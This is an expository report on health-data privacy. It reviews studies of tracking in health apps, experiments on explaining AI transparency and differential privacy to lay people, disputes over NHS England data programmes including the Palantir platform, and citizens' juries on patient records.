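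Jo, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *Expecting (Targeted Ads)?*, recorded traffic from 20 Android fertility apps in October 2025. Five sent advertising networks enough information to infer how a person was using the app, and two of these sent details such as the stage of a pregnancy. Some of this information was in web addresses, including one that ended in "after-miscarriage". A developer filling in a privacy label might not think of a web address as health information, though Jo and colleagues did not compare the traffic with the labels. Many apps showed advertisements without apparently sending health data, so accurate labels could help people choose between apps that look alike.

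Privacy policies are incomplete too, so users cannot rely on them to fill the gaps in a label. *What's On Your Mind?* (Georgiou, Lu and colleagues, 2026) examined 25 Android apps for mental health and life coaching, including several AI chatbots, and found that 24 contained tracking software their policies did not name. Software included in an app does not always run, but 19 of the 20 apps the researchers could use fully contacted at least one tracking service missing from the policy.

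Fourteen of the 25 policies disclosed that an outside AI service processed users' data, but only five named the company. The journaling app Rosebud, for example, named OpenAI, Anthropic and Groq. Others used phrases such as "AI services", from which users can learn that another company may receive their conversations, but not which company's rules to check.

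## Explaining the technology: how the model works and how data is protected

An accurate privacy label shows what data an app collects, but not what happens to that data inside the system. A company can also explain how its AI model reaches a result, or how a technique such as differential privacy limits what anyone can learn about one person. Researchers have tested both kinds of explanation on ordinary people. Describing a more transparent model made no detectable difference to how much data people would share. Describing the protection sometimes increased sharing, but in one experiment the description people understood least led to the most sharing.

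### A readable model and an opaque one

Some AI models are simple enough for a person to follow. A decision tree, for example, is a set of if-then rules, such as "if the user drinks coffee after 4 p.m. and sleeps badly, suggest cutting out the late coffee." But a neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, and even its developers may not be able to tell why it gave a particular answer.

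Rosenberger and colleagues tested whether this difference affects data sharing. In October 2023 they recruited 331 people through Prolific and analysed the answers of the 240 who passed the attention checks. Participants read about a fictional sleep app, SleepOptima, whose advice came from a human expert, a readable AI model or an opaque one, depending on their group. Each text had a matching picture of a medical expert, a decision tree or a neural network.

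| Source of the advice | People | Perceived transparency (1 to 7) | Willingness to share (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert | 83 | 5.41 | 5.85 |
| Readable AI model | 81 | 5.19 | 5.82 |
| Opaque AI model | 76 | 3.92 | 6.02 |

Participants noticed that one AI model was more transparent than the other, but they were no more willing to share data with it. They were slightly more willing to share data with the opaque model, though this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.196).

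With groups of about 80, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is a little over 0.4 points on this scale. The result is still fairly strong evidence against a large benefit, because the published averages are compatible with anything from a fall of about half a point to a rise of about 0.1 points when people read about the readable model instead of the opaque one.

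Willingness to share data was also near the top of the scale in every group, so it had little room to rise. This makes the experiment a poor guide to apps that many people are reluctant to use.

The researchers measured general privacy concern but did not test whether transparency reduces it. They treated concern as a moderator, a characteristic that might change how people react to a description, and found no detectable difference between the reactions of worried participants and the others. They did not report whether average concern differed between the experimental groups, and a short text about one app would probably not have changed such a general attitude much.

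The two AI descriptions differed in how understandable the model was but not in who would see the data. Reading about a decision tree therefore gave people no more reason to believe that the company wouldn't sell their sleep records. This fits the interviews in which app users cared more about which data an app used than about how its AI reached a decision.

Participants were also told only that the model was readable, and did not receive its advice or see the reasons for it. A user who learns that her afternoon coffee prompted a suggestion might find it more reasonable that the app asks about caffeine. Researchers would need a working app to test this.

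### Trust in AI

People who trusted AI more were also more willing to share data with it, especially if they had read about the readable model. In that group, each additional point of trust was associated with about 0.45 points more willingness to share, compared with 0.20 points in the opaque-model group and almost no difference in the human-expert group.

Rosenberger and colleagues' results do not establish that transparency persuades people who already trust AI, because the study compared each AI group only with the human-expert group. A rough calculation from the published standard errors suggests that the difference between the two AI groups falls just short of statistical significance (p ≈ 0.08).

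They also measured trust after people had read the description, which they acknowledge as a limitation. Someone who liked the decision tree might have reported both more trust in AI and more willingness to share data, without having trusted AI beforehand.

Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, tested whether explaining a particular result affects trust. They showed 750 healthy people a video of a symptom-checking chatbot that diagnosed either migraine or temporal arteritis, a much less familiar disease. Some people saw which answers had influenced the diagnosis, some saw what would have changed it, and some saw no explanation. For migraine, the type of explanation made no detectable difference to trust (p = 0.65). For temporal arteritis, there was only weak evidence of a difference (p = 0.09).

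Woodcock and colleagues suggest that explanations matter more when people know little about the disease. They measured trust in the explanation, not privacy concern or data sharing. A patient could trust the explanation for a diagnosis and still object to the company storing her symptoms.

### How differential privacy hides one person

Descriptions of privacy technology deal more directly with what others can learn from the data. Differential privacy adds random noise to statistics so that any one person's data barely changes the result.

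Suppose the migraine app's company runs a wellness scheme for a firm with 20 employees and publishes how many of them take antidepressants. A manager knows that 19 of them do not. If the published count is 1, he can tell that the remaining employee, Anna, does. If the company adds random noise to the count, it might publish 2.4 or −1.3 instead. The manager can still guess that Anna takes antidepressants whenever the number is closer to 1 than to 0, but he will often be wrong.

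A setting called epsilon (ε) controls the amount of noise, and a smaller ε means more noise and stronger privacy. Nanayakkara, Smart and colleagues (2023), in *What Are the Chances?*, calculated the odds for a workplace survey in which a manager knows everyone else's answer. Their figures also apply to Anna:

| ε | Reports that point to Anna if her data is included | Reports that point to Anna if it is left out | e^ε |
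|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52 of 100 | 48 of 100 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 61 of 100 | 39 of 100 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 82 of 100 | 18 of 100 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 93 of 100 | 7 of 100 | 55 |

The last column gives the mathematical guarantee. Any result is at most e^ε times as likely with Anna's data as without it. As *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) explains, taking part therefore changes the odds of a correct guess by a factor of at most e^ε. If the manager starts out 50% sure, a report can make him at most about 62% sure at ε = 0.5, but up to about 98% sure at ε = 4.

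Noise that hides one person has little effect on a large total. At ε = 0.5, it shifts the count by about 2 on average, which would obscure a count of 1 but hardly changes a count of 12,000.

Each further statistic weakens the protection, because the ε values add up. Nanayakkara and colleagues report that the US Census Bureau set a total ε of 19.61 for its 2020 redistricting data, spread over many queries. A company can truthfully claim to use differential privacy whether its ε is 0.1 or 20, so users learn little from that claim about how well it protects their data.

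### Where the noise goes in

The protection also depends on when the noise is added. In the central model, an organisation collects everyone's exact data and adds noise only to the statistics it publishes. In the local model, each person's phone adds noise before sending anything, so the organisation never receives the exact data.

Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *I need a better description*, set out what this means for a patient who shares medical records with a non-profit research organisation:

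| Who might learn the patient's exact history | Central model | Local model |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of published charts | No | No |
| Hackers who break into the organisation | Yes | No |
| Police with a court order | Yes | No |
| The organisation's data analysts | Yes | No |
| Other organisations that receive the data | Yes | No |

These answers describe a typical system. For example, an organisation that uses the central model can keep hackers out with encryption, but differential privacy does not provide that protection.

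The local model needs much more noise in total than the central model. *Towards Effective Differential Privacy Communication for Users' Data Sharing Decision and Comprehension* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2020) reports that its error is larger by a factor that grows with the square root of the number of users. With a million users, the error is on the order of a thousand times larger. A research organisation may therefore have a good reason to choose the central model, but it then has more to explain to patients.

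### What vague descriptions lead people to expect

Cummings and colleagues collected 76 public descriptions of differential privacy from companies, news outlets and academic publications. Most did not specify whether the model was central or local. The researchers condensed the 76 descriptions into six typical ones and recruited 1,208 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks. Half imagined that their doctor had asked them to share medical records for research, and the other half imagined a request to share their salary. Each person read one of the six descriptions or none.

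People who read a description containing the phrase "individuals incur almost no risk by joining the dataset" had 2.6 times the odds of believing that hackers could not get their information, compared with people who read no description. They were also more likely to think their data was safe from police with a court order (odds ratio 1.9), data analysts (2.5) and other organisations (2.3).

All four beliefs are correct for the local model and wrong for a typical central one. The same sentence could therefore inform users of one system and falsely reassure users of another. Even an assurance that only called differential privacy the "gold standard" roughly doubled the odds of believing that hackers could not get the data.

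Despite these higher expectations, none of the descriptions made people detectably more willing to share. The odds ratios ranged from 0.94 to 1.48. A moderate effect remains possible because the 95% confidence interval for the "almost no risk" description ran from 0.89 to 2.12.

A separate survey of 1,216 people helps explain this result. Cummings and colleagues asked which leaks people would want to know more about before sharing, then told them how likely those leaks were, with the level of risk assigned at random. Among people who cared about hacking, those told there was no risk had 3.0 times the odds of sharing as those told the risk was higher than that of a bank account breach. Ruling out access by police or other organisations roughly doubled the odds.

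Ruling out leaks through published charts had no clear effect (odds ratio 1.5, confidence interval 0.9 to 2.4), yet this is the only leak in the table that the central model prevents. An accurate description of the central model would therefore reassure people mainly about a risk that has little influence on their decision.

In a related explanation, Cummings and colleagues propose that descriptions often addressed a different leak from the one a reader cared about. Someone worried about her data going to other companies gains little from a description that reassures her about hackers.

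### Attentive readers and trusted names

Xiong and colleagues had earlier found that describing differential privacy increased sharing, but only of sensitive information. Their participants imagined installing a health app and decided how it could use their answers to 14 questions. Seven questions were sensitive, such as those about medication and substance use, and seven were less sensitive, such as one about height. Some participants read only about the benefits of sharing, and others also read a definition of central or local differential privacy.

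Across all the questions, people who had read only about the benefits agreed to let the app's server use their answers 50% of the time. The rate was 54% for people given the central definition and 50% for those given the local one, and neither differed significantly from the benefits-only group. For the sensitive questions alone, both definitions increased sharing.

Two problems weaken this evidence. The researchers showed the definition again to people who failed a question about it, and excluded those who failed again at the end, but they did not screen people who had read only about the benefits in this way. The analysis also treated each person's 14 answers as if they came from different people, which makes chance differences more likely to appear statistically significant.

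The two studies are compatible if a description persuades some people who read it carefully but has little effect on those who see it once, as Cummings's participants did. App users are more likely to see a privacy notice once than to read it carefully.

People did not need to understand a privacy protection well to be persuaded by it. In another of Xiong's experiments, 133 of 278 people agreed to share sensitive health information after reading one of several descriptions. Of these, 82 gave the privacy protection as a reason, but only 28 showed some understanding of how it worked. One participant thought it sounded like "a viable and trustworthy type of protection technique".

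Among the 142 people who gave reasons for refusing, 53 said the information was too sensitive, 47 distrusted the technique and 43 worried about leaks or hacking. Better wording might win over some of those who distrusted the technique, but it would probably do less for people who do not want an app to have their family's medical history under any conditions.

### Telling people who can still see the data

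People understand differential privacy better when they read about its consequences instead of its definition. Xiong and colleagues tested this with 540 people, who answered questions about what the technique meant for attackers, employees and others. One text defined the technique and another stated whether a break-in could expose the data. A third traced the data from the phone to the company and beyond. The table gives the share of correct answers:

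| Question and model | Definition | Consequences | Path of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers, central | 19% | 87% | 51% |
| Attackers, local | 26% | 77% | 78% |
| Employees, central | 28% | 41% | 48% |
| Employees, local | 27% | 40% | 76% |

The text about consequences worked very well for the question about attackers, which it answered directly, but much less well for the question about employees. People apparently did not infer that if hackers could find exact records in a database, staff could probably see them too. A useful explanation therefore has to name each group whose access might matter to a patient.

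Explaining the consequences also led people to prefer the more protective model. When told whether they had to rely on the company to keep their data safe, people agreed to let the server use it 59% of the time under the local model and 53% under the central one. With definitions alone, they had shared more under the central model, which is less protective. The experiment had no group without a description, so it can't show whether either text increased sharing overall.

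*Models Matter* extended the idea with a label that listed the five groups in the table above and whether each could see a patient's information. In an online survey, 698 people each read one of eight explanations of how a non-profit would protect their medical records. Those who saw a label gave about one more correct answer out of five than those who read a text based on Xiong's.

The test covered the same facts that the label listed, which gave the label an advantage. But if patients need those facts to decide, a text that leaves them out is a worse explanation.

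None of the explanations significantly affected sharing. The label alone had an odds ratio of 0.52 (confidence interval 0.26 to 1.04), so it may have discouraged a substantial number of people from sharing. The researchers do not regard this as a failure, because they hoped that a patient who was particularly worried about the police would refuse to share under the central model.

Some people struggled to accept the limits even when a diagram showed them. In earlier interviews, the researchers showed participants diagrams with a "privacy barrier" between the data and the published reports. Two of the four people who saw the central version thought the barrier would stop hackers, although the diagram put hackers on the same side as the data. Another participant understood that the barrier left the original data exposed, but said "it seems backwards to me".

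In the survey, 76 respondents also asked for more information about how the protection worked, including one with cybersecurity training who wanted "technical details". The label alone did not increase trust, but adding a short description of the noise roughly doubled the odds of a higher trust rating. The description did not further improve comprehension. Whether people felt they understood was almost unrelated to whether they answered correctly (a correlation of 0.085, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

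### Putting a number on the risk

A list of who can see the data does not show how much noise has been added to protect it. In *We Need a Standard* (2025), specialists in differential privacy discussed what a label should contain. Eight of them stressed ε because it directly determines the privacy guarantee, but few patients could tell from "ε = 2" whether to worry.

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested ways of explaining ε to 963 people. Participants imagined that their employer had asked whether they felt supported by their manager, who might retaliate if they answered no. Some read the odds in words. At ε = 0.5, they read that if they took part, 61 of 100 possible reports would lead the manager to believe they had answered no, compared with 39 if they did not take part. Others saw the same odds with rows of icons, and others saw examples of the noisy numbers the manager might receive.

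People who received any of these explanations were more willing to answer honestly than people who read a general description without ε. They were less willing to share when the protection was weaker. Each one-point increase in ε multiplied the odds of sharing by 0.81, so the odds at ε = 4 were about half those at ε = 0.5. One participant reasoned that the risk was "only slightly higher if I participate than if I don't".

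The sample numbers were the hardest to understand, yet they led to the most sharing. The odds of sharing were nearly four times as high among people who saw them as among people who read the general description. They were more than twice as high among people who saw the odds in words, and nearly twice as high among those who saw icons. A company that chose the explanation with the highest agreement rate would therefore pick the one that left people least able to judge the risk.

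The scenario was about work, not health, and the researchers asked about concern only before the explanation. The experiment therefore shows that people took the numbers into account, but it can't show whether the numbers reduced their concern.

Privacy warnings can also use numbers. In *Supporting Informed Self-Disclosure*, Krsek, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied estimates of how many people match the details in an online post. About 170 million people match "a woman in the US", but only about 11 million match "a woman in the US who plays tennis". Someone who asks for advice about depression and also mentions her age, town and tennis court may be one of only a handful of people who match.

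The researchers showed 44 Reddit users comic strips in which a character received such an estimate before posting, and asked them to write what happened next. In 74% of the outcomes participants described, the estimate made the character more aware of the risk. Most participants imagined moderate edits that kept the point of the post, and in 79 of the 132 stories the character avoided identification.

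In other stories, people became anxious or censored themselves. A person who deletes a question about suicidal thoughts may protect her identity but lose the support she wanted. Krsek and colleagues recommend showing how the system calculated the risk estimate and suggesting safer wording, or another source of help if the risk is too high. Nobody received an estimate about their own post, so the stories are predictions about how other people would behave, and real users might ignore the estimate.

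### What federated learning keeps on the phone

Federated learning trains an AI model without collecting everyone's raw data in one place. The company behind the migraine app would send a copy of its model to each phone. The phone would adjust the copy using the diary stored there and send back only the adjustments, which the company would combine to improve the model.

"Your diary never leaves your phone" would then be true but incomplete, because the adjustments do leave and can reveal something about the diary. Engineers sometimes also add differential privacy for this reason. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) recommends telling people exactly what data goes to the server and checking that they understand the protection before asking what they prefer.

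In 2022, *Caring Without Sharing* noted that little was known about how users would perceive systems based on federated learning. In one of Xiong's experiments on differential privacy, more people chose to let the app use sensitive answers only on the phone when the description emphasised that noise was added before the data left the phone. Xiong and colleagues suspect that people thought the protection applied only there. People might similarly misread a notice about federated learning and conclude that nothing leaves the phone.

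An explanation would also need to cover deletion. *Caring Without Sharing* raises the question of how a model can "forget" what it learned from a user. Someone can delete her migraine diary from her phone, but the company's model may still contain what it learned from the entries.

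## England's health-data programmes and citizens' juries

Patients who dislike what they learn about an app can delete it, but leaving a national health service is harder. England's National Health Service (NHS) holds records on almost everyone in the country. Since 2013, four attempts to use these records more widely have met opposition. Officials and hospitals told people too little or too late, but many people also objected to things that clearer wording would not have changed, mainly companies' access to the data.

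### care.data

In 2013 NHS England, which oversees the health service, announced a programme called care.data. It would copy coded information from the records of GPs (family doctors), link it to hospital records and make the linked data available for planning and research. In January 2014, NHS England sent a leaflet to about 26.5 million households. The leaflet did not name care.data or include an opt-out form, so anyone who objected had to contact their GP surgery. In a BBC poll of 860 people the following month, only 29% remembered receiving it.

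NHS England treated this as a communication problem and postponed the programme for six months to explain it better. That same month, newspapers reported that a society of actuaries had obtained hospital records covering 47 million patients for work on insurance premiums. The records came from an older collection, not from care.data, but a clearer explanation would not have reassured someone who thought insurers should never have had them. The government closed care.data in July 2016, after a review by Fiona Caldicott, then the National Data Guardian, the government's independent adviser on the use of patient data.

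Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods argued in *The Social Licence for Research* (2015) that care.data had legal authority but lacked a "social licence", meaning it went beyond what people expected and accepted. They gave three reasons: the programme offered weak grounds for trust, it broke with the GP's traditional role of keeping patients' confidences, and people doubted that it served the public good. A leaflet explaining a programme's purposes can't preserve patients' expectation that what they tell their GP stays in the surgery if the programme ends that arrangement.

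### The Royal Free and DeepMind

The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, told its patients even less. In 2015 it gave DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google, the records of about 1.6 million patients to test Streams, a phone app that alerted doctors to acute kidney injury. Streams applied a standard NHS formula to blood test results and did not use AI.

The trust believed it could rely on patients' implied consent because the app was for their direct care. In July 2017 the regulator, the ICO, found that the trust had broken data protection law. The trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their records to test an app, and they would not reasonably have expected it.

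The trust could have corrected that failure with a clear notice. But the ICO was also not persuaded that testing the app required 1.6 million records, and a notice would not have answered that objection to how much data the trust shared.

DeepMind had stressed its independence from Google, but in November 2018 it announced that its Streams team would move to Google. Patients reassured by the earlier statement had relied on an arrangement the company could change.

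That summer, researchers at Imperial College London surveyed 408 patients at another London hospital trust (Aggarwal, Farag and colleagues, 2021, *Patient Perceptions on Data Sharing and Applying Artificial Intelligence to Health Care*). The questionnaire opened with a short introduction to AI, electronic records and anonymisation. About 78% of patients were likely to let the NHS use their anonymised records for medical research, compared with 66% for universities and 26% for commercial organisations. When asked which outside organisations they would be comfortable giving data to, 47% accepted drug companies, 22% technology companies and 7% insurers.

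Some of this distrust could come from a lack of information, since only 24% of respondents said they knew at least a fair amount about how companies use health data for research. But a truthful explanation can also reduce support. In the same survey, 84% supported creating an anonymised set of hospital data for AI research at Imperial. Only 56% supported transferring their data to Imperial if there was "a very small chance" that someone could re-identify it. The two questions differ in other ways, but the second is more realistic, because anonymising detailed medical records rarely removes all risk of re-identification.

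### The 2021 plan to collect GP data

In May 2021, NHS Digital, which then ran the health service's data systems, announced that it would start collecting GP records from across England on 1 July. Patients had until 23 June to opt out. NHS Digital publicised the plan mainly online and through GP surgeries, and this time did not send leaflets to households. After protests from doctors and campaigners, the government moved the start to September and then, in July, postponed it indefinitely.

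Giving patients six weeks' notice and no letter was plainly a failure of communication, but most of the conditions ministers then set for restarting the plan concerned how the data would be handled. Patients who opted out later would be able to have their data deleted, and researchers would have to analyse the records inside a secure system instead of receiving copies. Ministers also promised a campaign to inform the public.

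The health innovation minister, James Frith, wrote in a letter that the plan pushed the share of people who had opted out of sharing their data from below 1% to above 5% (described in Stanciuc, 2026, *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*). The starting figure is probably too low, because the NHS had already carried over more than a million objections from the care.data period. Even so, the Guardian reported in August 2021 that more than a million people had opted out in a single month.

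The opt-outs are evidence of behaviour, which most of the experiments lack, but they don't show why people opted out. Some must have disliked the plan, while others may have opted out because of the deadline. Someone who has six weeks to decide, and cannot withdraw the data afterwards, has good reason to refuse first and read the details later. If people prefer choices they can revise, as Cofone found, the promise of deletion might have kept some of them from opting out.

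Nicola Byrne, the current National Data Guardian, wrote about the next programme in *The NHS Federated Data Platform* (2023). She called the 2021 plan well-intentioned but cited it in a discussion of "high-profile setbacks and failures".

### The Federated Data Platform

To schedule an operation, hospital staff may have to check several computer systems to see what the patient needs and which theatres are free. The Federated Data Platform connects such systems. In *What's happening with the NHS Federated Data Platform?*, Powell (2026) explains that each participating hospital trust controls its own version, while NHS England runs a national one. Local organisations remove names and NHS numbers before sharing data nationally.

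In November 2023, NHS England awarded the contract to a group led by Palantir, an American data-analysis company that also works for armed forces and immigration authorities. The deal was worth up to £330 million over seven years, with an option to end it after three.

NHS England has published a good deal about the platform. Its main assurance is that NHS organisations control the data and suppliers cannot use it for their own purposes. Palantir adds that it handles the data only on the NHS's instructions and that the data stays in the UK. These facts are relevant to someone who fears that Palantir will sell her records.

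In June 2026, it emerged that the official account had left out that external staff could see identifiable patient information. Byrne had not known this, despite assurances in NHS England's data protection impact assessment, which sets out privacy risks and safeguards (Digital Health's *Data guardian seeks clarification on Palantir patient data access*, 2026). According to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request*, three Palantir engineers had administrative access to the part of the system in question. On 15 June, another 33 engineers from various suppliers had more limited access for particular projects. NHS England said this use of suppliers was common practice and that it would update the assessment.

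In a later statement, the National Data Guardian (2026) acknowledged that many members of the public had contacted her office about contractors' access. An ordinary patient had little chance of learning about this access from NHS England's assurances if the official adviser on patient data had not.

NHS England can correct an incomplete explanation, but many objections concern Palantir itself. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Palantir NHS data platform* that by September 2026 more than 44,000 people had filed legal objections to the platform's use of their records. Campaigners object to Palantir's work for the Israeli military and US immigration enforcement. A Palantir executive has said that its technology helped to locate hostages in Gaza and was not used for military targeting. NHS England replied to the objections by repeating that NHS organisations control the data. Someone who does not want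 the NHS to do business with Palantir could believe this and still object.

Patients also cannot opt out of Palantir's data platform, although their hospital can decline to use it. They can opt out only of secondary uses of their data, such as planning and research (Mathieson, 2026, *NHS patients can't opt out of Palantir's data platform*). A patient who opts out in protest at Palantir may therefore withhold her records from medical research while her hospital still uses the platform for her care. A clear notice would have to explain this, which might well make her angrier.

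Frith's letter, dated 21 August 2026, has the best available figures on how people have reacted. About 20,000 people opted out of data sharing when NHS England announced the platform in 2023, and another 60,000 did so in the four months before the letter. That is about 0.1% of England's population, far fewer than opted out in 2021. Frith attributed the recent rise to media interest, but also told MPs he was "concerned about mistrust of Palantir" and its effect on people's willingness to share data.

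The four months include June, when the news about the engineers came out, so some people may have opted out because the news gave them more accurate information. The totals do not distinguish these opt-outs from those prompted by the campaigns. A small number of opt-outs also does not prove that few people are worried, because opting out would not remove their data from the platform.

An explanation can also stop being true. When the NHS set up the platform, ministers told MPs that "GP data will not be part of the national platform". In November 2026 the campaign group Foxglove published a note that a Palantir executive had sent to a health minister in February, arguing that GP data should be included (Campbell, 2026, *WhatsApps show Palantir lobbying to include GP data in NHS Federated Data*). The executive called the logic of joining up GP and hospital data "unarguable" and advised the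 minister that the change would be "one to get ahead of and explain". This was lobbying, not government policy, but the executive was recommending an explanation as a way to head off opponents. If the change went ahead, patients who had accepted the platform because it excluded their GP records would have reason to feel misled.

On 16 November 2026, the government announced that Palantir's NHS contract would end in March 2029, according to *WIN* (2026) by Good Law Project, which had campaigned against the company. The government could have ended the contract in March 2027, so the decision gives Palantir two more years. The government will start looking for a new supplier in the second half of 2027, and Frith did not say whether Palantir could bid (Stan, 2026, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*).

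A month earlier, Byrne had advised Frith to give public and professional trust "substantial weight" when evaluating suppliers, but did not recommend a decision on the contract (National Data Guardian's *NDG advises minister on public and professional trust in the FDP*, 2026). On this view, a health service should consider before signing a contract whether people will trust the company, since a publicity campaign afterwards may not persuade them. Choosing a different supplier would answer the objection to Palantir, but it would not satisfy people who want no company involved, like some of the Quebec respondents who trusted public researchers more than private ones.

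### O'Neill on transparency and trust

Before these disputes, the philosopher Onora O'Neill had questioned the link between openness and trust in *A Question of Trust*, her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures. She observed that public institutions were disclosing more than ever but did not seem to be trusted more. She argued that transparency reduces secrecy, but deception damages trust more than secrecy does. In her view, an organisation can publish a great deal and still mislead people, and the volume of information can make the deception harder to spot.

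O'Neill also thinks the goal should be for people to trust those who are trustworthy and distrust those who are not, rather than to trust more. In later work she describes trustworthiness as honesty, competence and reliability, and argues that people need information they can understand and check in order to judge it. A notice at the Royal Free would have made the transfer of 1.6 million records more transparent without making the hospital more careful about how many records it shared.

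Openness may make organisations more trustworthy, because they behave better when outsiders can see what they are doing. The platform provides some evidence for this, since NHS England agreed to revise its assessment after campaigners and Byrne raised the issue of the engineers' access. But that took people with the time and expertise to ask questions. O'Neill argues that transparency is not enough by itself, though she accepts that it can help people who are able to follow up on what they read. Most patients who receive a leaflet can't do that, because they have no one to question.

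### Three days of evidence

Citizens' juries give ordinary people that opportunity. Organisers choose a small group that resembles the population, pay them to hear and question experts for several days, and ask them to vote. *Investigating the Extent to Which Patients Should Control Access to Patient Records* (Tully, Bozentko and colleagues, 2018) describes two three-day juries in Greater Manchester, each with 17 people. The researchers selected the jurors from 355 applicants to match the population in age, sex, ethnicity, education and views on privacy.

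The jurors considered a plan much like care.data. An NHS body would link GP and hospital records, remove names and addresses, and let other organisations use the linked records for approved purposes. The organisers told the jurors a small risk of identification would remain. A GP described what records contain, and a manager from the Information Commissioner's Office explained the law. A health researcher then argued for wider use, a privacy campaigner argued for more patient control, and an ethicist presented arguments on both sides. The jurors spent more than half their time discussing.

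They answered the same questions privately at the start and at the end. The table adds the two juries together:

| Who should have access to the records? | Yes before, of 34 | Yes after, of 34 |
|---|---|---|
| NHS staff deciding which services to fund | 17 | 32 |
| NHS staff researching prescribing | 29 | 32 |
| University staff researching prescribing | 23 | 29 |
| Drug company considering research on a genetic disease | 12 | 22 |
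| Council staff planning care homes | 10 | 16 |
| Company paid by a hospital to compare death rates | 6 | 16 |
| Insurer setting premiums | 2 | 4 |

Support rose for every user, including the companies, although 30 of the 34 jurors would still refuse the insurer access. The number who preferred an opt-out system, in which the NHS uses a patient's records unless she objects, also rose, from 20 to 23, while the number who wanted the NHS to ask each patient first fell from 10 to 4.

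Tully and colleagues report that 17 jurors became more willing to share data and two moved towards more patient control. The answers about consent were more mixed. Twelve jurors switched to an option that gave patients less control, four switched to one that gave them more, and three switched to or from "other". The totals in the table also don't show changes that cancel out. In the second jury, support for university researchers stayed at 14 because three people changed their minds in each direction.

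One juror became suspicious of the reasons for linking the data and of the jury's role in making the linkage look legitimate. Tully and colleagues conclude that more information will not necessarily produce more trust.

### Commercial uses on trial

A later pair of juries considered companies in more detail. Tully, Hassan and colleagues (2019), in *Commercial use of health data*, describe two four-day juries in Manchester and York, each with 18 members. Connected Health Cities, a government-funded programme that used patient data to improve care in the north of England, commissioned them. The jurors judged four projects it was planning and four possible commercial uses, again before and after the hearings:

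| Proposed use of patient data | Acceptable before, of 36 | Acceptable after, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Help paramedics recognise strokes | 30 | 35 |
| Identify frail older people who need extra care | 30 | 22 |
| Improve care for alcohol-related problems | 23 | 29 |
| Plan for demand in emergency departments | 26 | 23 |
| Drug company studying diabetes prescriptions | 18 | 27 |
| Software company training a system to diagnose sepsis | 13 | 30 |
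| Developer of a fitness app | 7 | 2 |
| Health club chain studying heart attack risk | 9 | 0 |

The sepsis software, the only use on the list that clearly involved machine learning, gained the most support. Eighteen jurors came to accept it, and only one who had accepted it became unsure. But the same hearings turned jurors against the fitness app and the health club.

Jurors accepted the software company's request for details of individual patients' symptoms and diagnoses because the software might save lives. The health club asked only for totals, such as how many heart attack patients smoked, but jurors rejected its request because they thought it would mainly benefit the club, whatever safeguards applied. Privacy risk cannot explain these decisions. In the privacy calculus, jurors weighed the public benefit as well as the risk to themselves.

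Twenty-one jurors said they had changed their minds about commercial use, often because they felt better informed, particularly about how the data would be protected. Across both juries, the number unwilling to let medical researchers use their records with names removed fell from eight to two. Five other jurors went from "very willing" to "fairly willing".

Support also fell for two public projects, for reasons that had little to do with data. Some jurors thought that visits to frail older people would be intrusive, or doubted that the NHS could afford the extra care. Others suspected that the emergency department project would be used as an excuse for closures. One asked how anyone could plan for accidents, since they are unexpected. Hospitals do forecast demand for emergency care, so at least one misunderstanding remained after four days of evidence.

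Neither study tested jurors' knowledge or measured privacy concern with a standard questionnaire. But the reasons jurors gave suggest that many had learned to distinguish between uses of data they had earlier treated as the same, which is some evidence that their judgements became better founded.

In June 2017, a shorter citizens' jury in Scotland reached a similar view after spending two days considering research on stored blood samples from newborn babies. Members had reservations about companies and data security, but after hearing experts they overwhelmingly supported the research, with conditions (*Feasibility and ethics of using data from the Scottish newborn blood spot*).

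### Small numbers, chosen witnesses and everyone else

A jury of 17 or 18 people is too small to estimate what a whole country would think, and Tully and colleagues do not claim that their results are statistically representative. They ran two juries each time to see whether different people would reach similar conclusions. On the sepsis software, both juries ended with 15 of 18 in favour, up from eight and five. The juries agreed less about frail older people, with nine in favour in Manchester and 13 in York.

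Using a second jury did not protect against biased witnesses, because both juries heard the same ones. The organisers also had an interest in the result. In the commercial trial, the director of Connected Health Cities presented its planned projects, and its director of public engagement, Mary Tully, appeared as an impartial witness. Both also co-wrote the paper. One juror felt the programme had "already made their mind up" and had left the most contentious uses until people were tired. Several jurors thought the questioning of witnesses seemed rehearsed.

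As precautions against bias, facilitators from outside the programme ran the sessions, a journalist argued for caution about commercial use, and an independent panel reviewed the impartial witnesses' slides. The researchers also published the materials so that others could check them. At the end, 32 of the 36 jurors said the facilitators had not tried to influence them at all. This suggests there was little open pressure, but jurors may not have noticed the effect of the choice of witnesses or the order of the sessions. Support fell for four of the eight uses, including two of the programme's own projects, which is better evidence that the organisers did not simply get the answers they wanted.

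Neither study had a comparison group, so the expert evidence may not have caused all the changes. Jurors also listened to each other for days, and some may have moved towards the majority view. Researchers could give half of a larger sample the same facts in writing, without witnesses or discussion, to measure the effect of the facts alone.

Few people will ever receive an explanation this thorough. Jurors in the commercial trial received £400 each, and paying that to England's roughly 45 million adults would cost about £18 billion, excluding venues and other expenses. Tully and colleagues suggest using what jurors say to design public information campaigns that reach more people, and do not expect juries to replace such campaigns. A leaflet based on these juries would state who profits from each use and what patients gain, which the care.data leaflet did not make clear. But its readers could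 not question an expert, and nobody has shown that it would change opinion in the same way.

Another reply is that most people do not need to hear the evidence if they are content to let a well-informed group decide for them, as they do with criminal juries and research ethics committees. Whether the public would accept this for health data is uncertain. Voters cannot remove jurors, and someone who objects to Palantir may not care that 17 jurors were persuaded. The NHS would also have to follow verdicts it found inconvenient. If it turned down the health club because no juror would accept it, patients who had never heard of the jury would benefit.

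## Privacy promises that failed in health apps and chatbots

People who install a health app usually have to take the company's word for what happens to their data, whereas citizens' jurors can question a witness they doubt. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that mislead consumers. In three cases between 2021 and 2023, it alleged that the period tracker Flo, the prescription discount service GoodRx and the therapy service BetterHelp had promised to protect health information while passing some of it to advertising or analytics companies. All three settled.

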